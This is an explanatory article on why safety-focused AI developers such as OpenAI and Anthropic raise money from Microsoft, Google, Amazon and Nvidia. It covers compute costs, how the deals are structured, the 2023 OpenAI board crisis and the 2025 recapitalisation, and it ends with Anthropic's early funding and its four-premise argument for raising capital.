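# Why safety-focused AI labs take large minority investments from big technology companies

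## What frontier AI costs and how a minority investment works

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some companies that build frontier models say that reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason they exist. The best-known of these safety-focused developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Between them, the two companies have taken many billions of dollars from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia.

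Most of these deals are minority investments, in which the investor buys less than half of the company and so doesn't get a majority of votes from the stake by itself. The buyers are also strategic investors, meaning they do other business with the company they fund. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, Anthropic calls the big cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

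Safety-focused labs take money from companies that compete in the same field in large part because frontier AI is expensive to develop and few organisations can pay for it.

### What a frontier developer pays for

A frontier developer pays for research and training, running its finished models for customers, and staff. Its largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models.

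A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final run for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It counted electricity and the depreciation of the hardware during the run, and found that the cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts later data from the research group Epoch AI, up to July 2026. In 2023 dollars, the cost of the most expensive run to date rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions now, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The cost has therefore about doubled each year since GPT-4, which is the low end of the earlier range. On these estimates, which are very uncertain,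 no run has yet reached the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues expected by 2027.

The final training run is a small part of the research bill, though. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. A lab with only enough money for one leading training run could not afford the research needed to work out how to do it.

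Anthropic spends less on running models for customers than on research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including about $2.4 billion to serve paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, so serving customers more than covers its own cost. Anthropic needs outside money for research and for capacity it orders long before that capacity earns anything.

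Staff costs are harder to isolate. For a few models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues attributed 29–49% of development cost to research staff, including their equity. Spending on compute has since grown faster than most payrolls could. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

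| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion (a third of 2025) | The Korea Times |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | The Korea Times |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Hindustan Times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI |

### Where the money can come from

Donations give a lab money without adding an owner or a creditor. But donors get no financial return, and they would have had to give nearly $10 billion in three months to cover the amount in the last row of the table.

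Revenue leaves the lab just as free, but it arrives after the lab has to spend. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, little more than a third of its operating expenses. It didn't make a quarterly operating profit until the spring of 2026, when it made close to $1 billion. It was also buying computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needed it. Amodei has said that the company could go bankrupt if growth came a year later than he had planned for.

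Venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds buy shares hoping they will rise in value, and they can now invest very large sums. In May 2026 four investment firms led a round that raised $65 billion for Anthropic, according to an announcement posted by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund. By then Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year. A lab with little to sell would struggle to raise that much from investors who want only a financial return.

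Debt has been more available than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its sales were below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt, although part of the gap reflects the order in which lenders are repaid. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which weakens any claim that a lab must sell shares to a cloud company. But most of these lenders relied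 on Broadcom, which has its own interest in the chips, so the borrowing still left Anthropic dependent on a company with a strategic interest in the deal.

The public offering came last, in November 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That raised about $93.5 billion before fees, a small part of it for the co-founders. Strategic investors still took part, with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies buying another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

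Large technology companies could pay earlier because AI was one investment among many for them and they were already building AI capacity. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. A lab building from scratch would also need a power connection, permits and a place in the queue for chips. Cloud companies already have these, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

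That makes a cloud company a different sort of investor from a pension fund with the same amount of cash. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. So by mid-2026, Anthropic was shorter of compute than of money. Microsoft's support for OpenAI shows the same imbalance. According to The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*, Microsoft puts its total spending at more than $100 billion, of which $13 billion was investment and the rest went on building and running infrastructure.

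### The parts of a deal

An investor can pay in cash, which the lab can spend anywhere unless the contract restricts it. The investor can also pay in cloud credit, which is prepaid computing time that the lab can use only on the investor's own machines.

In return, the investor receives shares or a convertible note, which is a loan that it can exchange for shares on terms agreed in advance. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion through a note that converts into 10% of the lab. If the lab's value later reaches $50 billion, the note is worth about $5 billion, and the lab records a $4 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, explains Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in this way, with $72.4 billion of it coming from notes and similar instruments that had risen in value.

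Non-voting stock, such as Anthropic's Class N, gives its holder a claim on profits but no say in electing directors. An investor may separately negotiate a board seat or an observer seat. A board member votes on the company's main decisions, while an observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. An observer still learns a good deal about the company, which matters when the investor sells a rival product.

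Investors often make large investments in instalments. In 2026, Google committed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion when Anthropic meets certain milestones, according to DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. The choice of milestones affects what a lab has a financial reason to prioritise, such as increasing sales or building computing capacity.

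The contract may also contain a spending commitment, in which the lab promises to buy a minimum amount of compute whether or not it uses it. This commitment can be much larger than the investment. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* reports that in April 2026 Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to buy $100 billion of Amazon's compute. Finally, the investor may resell the lab's models through its own cloud. The customer pays the cloud company, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the lab.

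### Following $1 billion round

In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company called Halden pays $1 billion in cash for 10% of a lab, in non-voting stock. The lab promises to spend $800 million of it on Halden's cloud and uses the other $200 million for salaries. Halden spends $500 million on chips, buildings and power to provide the compute.

| Step | Halden's cash | The lab's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Halden buys its stake | −$1,000 million | +$1,000 million |
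| The lab rents compute from Halden | +$800 million | −$800 million |
| Halden pays for chips, buildings and power | −$500 million | no change |
| The lab pays its staff | no change | −$200 million |
| Result | −$700 million | zero |

Halden now owns a tenth of the lab for a net $700 million, and it can report $800 million of new cloud sales that its own money paid for. Critics call such arrangements circular deals. But $700 million has left the two companies and gone to chipmakers, builders, power companies and researchers, and the lab has received real computing.

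The stake's net cost to Halden depends on whether it had idle machines. If it did, and running them added only $50 million in electricity costs, its net outlay falls to $250 million. If other customers were waiting for the same machines, Halden would have earned the $800 million anyway, so the stake costs it the full $1 billion compared with doing no deal. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. For that year at least, the net cost therefore seems closer to $1 billion, which weakens the charge that cloud companies are buying their own sales, though the charge would become stronger if demand fell.

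Cloud credit worth $800 million would have left the lab in the same position, as would cash plus a spending commitment. Cash with no commitment would have been better, because the lab could have asked Halden's competitors for a lower price.

If new investors value the lab at three times the price Halden paid, Halden records a paper gain of about $2 billion, far more than it could make on the compute. Companies do report gains like this. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, primarily from its non-voting Anthropic stock. If the lab had committed to spend $5 billion on compute over five years, it would still owe $4.2 billion after spending the first $800 million, and that money would have to come from customers or another investor.

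### Votes, dependence and incentives

Halden has no votes, but it probably still has some influence. An investor can influence a lab through votes, the lab's dependence on it as a supplier, and the incentives that the investment terms create.

Voting rights let an investor decide matters such as who sits on the board or whether the lab may sell itself. The company's legal documents mostly determine these rights. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, all of it non-voting, so looking only at votes would show almost no influence.

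A lab depends on an investor when the investor also supplies something the lab needs and could delay it, withhold it or change its price. Three things measure this dependence better than the size of the investor's stake: the share of the lab's compute that comes from the investor, the share of its sales that passes through the investor's cloud, and the time the lab would need to move elsewhere. The investor can also depend on the lab, since a supplier that has built data centres for one customer needs that customer to keep paying.

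A lab that owes minimum payments for years must keep its sales growing, even if no investor tells it to, and the surest way to do that is to release more capable models. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases stood at about $900.9 billion at the end of September 2026, with $70.7 billion due within a year. A lab that rented the same machines from a company holding none of its shares would owe the same amount. Some of the pressure that critics attribute to big technology investors therefore comes from the amount of computing power labs commit to, and would remain if the money came from banks or the stock market.

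Supporters of these deals argue that a safety-focused developer must raise very large sums to stay near the frontier. They say it has to be there to study the most capable models and influence what other developers do.

Critics respond that this money gives investors power over the lab, even when their shares carry no votes. They add that even if investors never use that power, the terms of the investment give the lab reasons to scale faster than is safe.

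## OpenAI and Microsoft: the first large investment and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit and owed nobody a financial return. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, and by early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. He sued in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. The case made emails, text messages and depositions public. Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to help his case, and OpenAI published others to help its own, so both sides may have left out unfavorable ones.

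In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust failed for the same reason. The jury therefore never had to decide whether taking investors' money broke OpenAI's promises to its donors. Microsoft told Fortune (2026) that it welcomed the decision and remained committed to its work with OpenAI. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was still open.

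### Why donations were not enough

The founders' first worry was Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails both sides released. Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

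Cloud companies made up part of the difference with discounts. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same price, provided that OpenAI tried Microsoft's software tools and promoted them to other developers. Musk replied that the terms made him nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the requirement to promote its tools, settled on $50 million and let either side end the agreement at any time. OpenAI could refuse conditions at this stage because it needed little computing and had another supplier.

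In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed more computing power than they had thought. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's research head, explained why in an update that June. A big cluster had once let a lab run more experiments at the same time but hadn't made any single experiment much faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

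In July he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year, which donors could have paid. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought that with less than $10 billion of hardware, OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

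OpenAI asked Microsoft for a larger donation because it wanted about 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Musk pitched the idea to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. One of Nadella's cloud executives told him the cost made it a non-starter, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. OpenAI, founded less than two years earlier as an alternative to Google, rented Google's machines instead.

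By the autumn of 2017 the founders agreed that they probably needed a for-profit company, but couldn't agree who would control it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk put it a little more softly in his own emails, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared a structure in which he could become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

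The emails leave more room for doubt than OpenAI's later account does about whether the founders had run out of donors. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed, noted in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a serious effort. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Zilis also recorded that one donor might give much more if OpenAI remained a non-profit, and that Altman had mentioned $100 million. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

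Even the money in the optimistic estimate wouldn't have lasted long. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked for Musk at Tesla, calculated that month that Google's lab DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might now be spending $500 million a year. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. A for-profit company would bring in investment, he wrote, but its investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". OpenAI also considered selling digital tokens to the public, but the idea worried its safety staff and Musk refused to support it. In December 2018 Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He had wanted the lab to join Tesla, which gave him a reason to be pessimistic, but his figure was close to what Microsoft would invest.

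All of these estimates assume that OpenAI had to keep up with Google. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, makes that assumption explicit by saying that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This is an early form of the capital argument. A non-profit with $100 million could have done a great deal of safety research on smaller models, but it couldn't have led the field, which the founders had decided was part of the mission.

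It is unclear whether OpenAI was candid with its donors about its for-profit plans. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the entry the most damaging evidence against the company. In a March 2018 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew of the plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

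### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's terms

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under its non-profit. It called the company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the non-profit owned everything above that. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

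The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling OpenAI cloud computing. Strategic investors look for this kind of return, and the cap did not limit it.

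Microsoft had turned down a much smaller request two years earlier. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, Nadella testified that as OpenAI's computing bills rose in 2018, Microsoft was no longer comfortable treating OpenAI's discount as a marketing expense. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had decided it was time to move from charity to business, he said yes. Microsoft also invested because of competition with Google. In June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising.

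Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It also received a less noticed right to vote on "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution, payments to partners or a change in the company's structure. These decisions needed the approval of OpenAI's investors, who voted in proportion to the money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of that money, so it could block any attempt to reorganise the company, even though it had no seat on the board and no say in choosing the chief executive.

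In September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. A few months later Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In March 2021 the two companies agreed that Microsoft would invest up to another $2 billion. They didn't make the deal public until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion.

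Fortune (2023) saw documents showing that under the 2023 deal, Microsoft would take a share of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its capital and a further return. Fortune wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand over control during that time. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. According to GeekWire, a footnote added 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. Nadella confirmed the numbers but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

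Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, because the non-profit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive. They could also end Microsoft's access to all later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In theory, this clause protected the mission, but it also meant that Microsoft would lose access just when the technology became most valuable. Microsoft therefore had good reason to earn its money early or to renegotiate. It renegotiated in 2025.

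Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In April 2022 he wrote to colleagues that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM. IBM had hired a young Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers, and Microsoft then became the more important company.

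### Evidence that the partnership sped up deployment

The clearest evidence of pressure from Microsoft comes from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied work and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment. Murati testified that he told her the same thing. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business products. Microsoft could bring this about without a vote because OpenAI wanted an investment that could reach $10 billion.

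The launch of ChatGPT is weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 without telling all of its directors in advance, and two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. In the published messages, nobody at Microsoft asks for the launch. Nadella encouraged Altman in January 2023 to start charging for ChatGPT soon, but Altman already wanted to, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to serve everyone trying to use it.

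Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is a better example of an investor moving faster than the lab. Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023, and the chatbot soon gave users inaccurate and strange answers. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly because it might take time to reduce such answers, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

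At the time, it was less clear which company had pushed for what. Fortune (2023) asked why Microsoft had chosen such a powerful model over a smaller, better-behaved one, and why OpenAI might have encouraged the choice. Microsoft said little about what it knew. The account of OpenAI's warning came out four months later, when both companies had an interest in how outsiders divided the blame, so it deserves some caution.

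Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, with Bing users in India. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such models first, but it hadn't approved this one. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Windows Central, the test was part of the background to Altman's dismissal. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode under oath, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the companies needed to get used to following their own safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

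In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI. They didn't focus on whether the test had taken place. In its general account of the review process, a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the joint board dated from 2021, well before any law required one, and that it had reviewed several frontier models. The board was therefore a real safeguard, but Microsoft had a licence and a search engine, which were enough for it to release a model before the board had finished reviewing it.

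### November 2023, step by step

On Thursday 16 November 2023 four directors told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to take over temporarily. The four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was dismissed and said in a short public statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

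The directors hadn't consulted Microsoft. Murati rang Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match their pay and unvested shares.

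On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Most of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return, and he asked Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible new directors. GeekWire later reported the names. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Scott gave her a "strong, strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, a software executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who would stay on. Smith thought Summers was too risky. Altman asked whether Microsoft would accept him,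 and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. OpenAI announced that night that Altman was coming back as chief executive with those three as the board.

A few weeks later Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat. It gave up the seat in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024), while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### Why the directors lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft, their largest investor, had no vote, yet they were defeated in five days. Microsoft's power, the employees' shares and the directors' own mistakes can each explain part of this.

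Musk's lawyers argued that the messages about candidates proved how much influence Microsoft had over a charity in which it had no formal role. GeekWire called this influence "a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Summers's appointment partly supports him, since Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. But neither of the people Nadella objected to joined, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom he had suggested, later did.

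Nadella testified that he had turned down Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, he replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That was a sensible aim for an investor, but it differed from the dismissed directors' aim of overseeing Altman on behalf of the mission.

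Microsoft's more important contribution was its job offer to OpenAI's employees. The offer made their threat to resign much more convincing, because Microsoft could replace what they would lose with salaries, money for their shares, computing power and a licence to the technology they had been working on. Nadella said that he would have preferred not to hire them, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to a competitor. A competitor probably would have hired them. Some of Microsoft's power that weekend therefore came from being a rich technology company that wanted AI researchers, and it would have had that power without a stake in OpenAI.

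Employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had promised them interests in a company that might collapse if they left or if Altman didn't return, and the $25 billion estimate is a rough indication of what those interests were worth. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his own stake was then worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Yet he was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, so a large financial interest didn't determine how everyone acted.

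The order of events also suggests that money wasn't the only motive. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Several researchers left on the Friday night, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. McCauley testified that Altman and Brockman were reported to be calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Employees signed out of loyalty, fear for the company and fear for their own shares, and the trial evidence can't separate these motives.

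The directors made both problems worse. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare and Microsoft almost no warning. They never explained in detail what Altman had been dishonest about. Nadella testified that he hadn't received a specific reason beyond the public statement, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

Nadella had an interest in saying so, but Murati's account is harder to dismiss. She testified that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. If the directors couldn't persuade a senior executive who shared some of their complaints, they had little hope of persuading several hundred employees who had heard none of them.

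The directors' silence seems to have lost them the support of employees they might have won over, and they couldn't run the company without its staff. Microsoft's offer then removed the main risk of leaving. A better-prepared board might have withstood either a staff loyal to Altman or a determined investor. It's hard to see how any board could have withstood both, because the directors' legal control of OpenAI didn't let them make its researchers stay.

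### The recapitalisation of 2025 and the later investors

OpenAI's 2019 structure still limited investors' profits, and by 2024 the company wanted more money than investors would provide on those terms. It announced in December 2024 that it would replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which issues ordinary shares but has a public purpose written into its founding documents.

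SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was leading a funding round that depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft could block the conversion with the approval right it had bought for $1 billion in 2019. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and no role on the board, but that its approval rights covered the conversion. SoftBank's deadline made Microsoft's right more valuable, because OpenAI would lose the new money if it took too long to satisfy Microsoft.

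Microsoft and OpenAI first had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122–177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The deal closed on 28 October 2025 at an implied valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft's stake was 27%, worth about $135 billion. GeekWire reported on the terms of the 2025 agreement and of a further amendment in 2026.

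| Subject | Before October 2025 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return | Limited by a cap | Ordinary shares with no cap |
| OpenAI's new cloud contracts | Microsoft had the right of first refusal | OpenAI can choose the supplier, but must buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Ended for future models if OpenAI's board declared AGI | Runs through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
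| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must make the declaration |
| Sale of OpenAI's products | Restricted | Open to any cloud provider |

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a minority stake worth about $130 billion. SFist reports that it also kept control of the company under an agreement with California's attorney general. But Nadella acknowledged in court that he didn't know of any full-time employee at the non-profit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced.

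Within a week, OpenAI used its new freedom to sign a seven-year, $38 billion computing contract with Amazon. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank also provided capital, and a funding round that closed in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. According to Windows Central, Microsoft was reported that year to be considering a lawsuit against OpenAI, but the two companies loosened their agreement again instead.

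OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now worked with several. This makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. If Microsoft delays a data centre or raises its prices, OpenAI can give new work to another provider, and it can reach customers who use other clouds. Microsoft has also used up its strongest bargaining leverage, since OpenAI no longer needs its permission to leave the capped-profit structure.

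However, the change is smaller financially than legally. OpenAI promised $288 billion to Microsoft and Amazon in those few days, 87% of it to Microsoft. The total was about 14 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion. The newer investors also supply one another or add credibility to one another's deals. Nvidia, for example, makes many of the chips that Microsoft and Amazon rent to OpenAI, so adding it as an investor doesn't give OpenAI an independent source of compute. In 2022 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in sales before it would invest again, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had to grow many times over to pay its bills, regardless of which investor influenced it most.

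## Anthropic's case for raising capital

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest rival. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). They had a research plan, but "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn.

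Dario Amodei knew what money could do for AI research. In 2014 he left academia for the Chinese search company Baidu, which had given the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million, according to the technology newsletter Big Technology.

### The first backers

Anthropic first raised money from people who shared its founders' worries about AI risk. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and funder of AI safety research, led a $124 million round that included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By April 2022 Anthropic had about 40 employees and had raised another $580 million, intended for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. About $500 million of this came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then donating large sums to work on AI risk.

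Tallinn has since written that the founders could have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He thinks they chose backers like him to keep investors' desire for profit from playing a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic's founders took the control argument seriously from the start and tried to answer it by choosing their investors carefully. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and thought owning shares might bias him in its favour.

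FTX supplied about 70% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, in return for non-voting shares in Anthropic. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Anthropic had already received the money and could continue its research, but it lost the only sympathetic backer that had invested on that scale. FTX's administrators later sold the shares to repay creditors. Choosing a sympathetic investor therefore gave Anthropic no lasting protection, because the investor's shares could end up with any willing buyer.

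The next investors had more ordinary reasons to invest. By early 2023, Google had reportedly invested between $300 million and $400 million for about a tenth of Anthropic. In May, the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round, which Google also joined.

### The argument in four premises

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March, gives the company's fullest early version of the capital argument. Combined with Amodei's interviews, it comes to four premises:

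1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a safety-focused developer builds it.
2. Some safety problems, and some methods for solving them, appear only in large models.
3. Large models are expensive, so a developer that wants to study them must raise a lot of money.
4. A developer at the frontier can influence what other companies and governments do.

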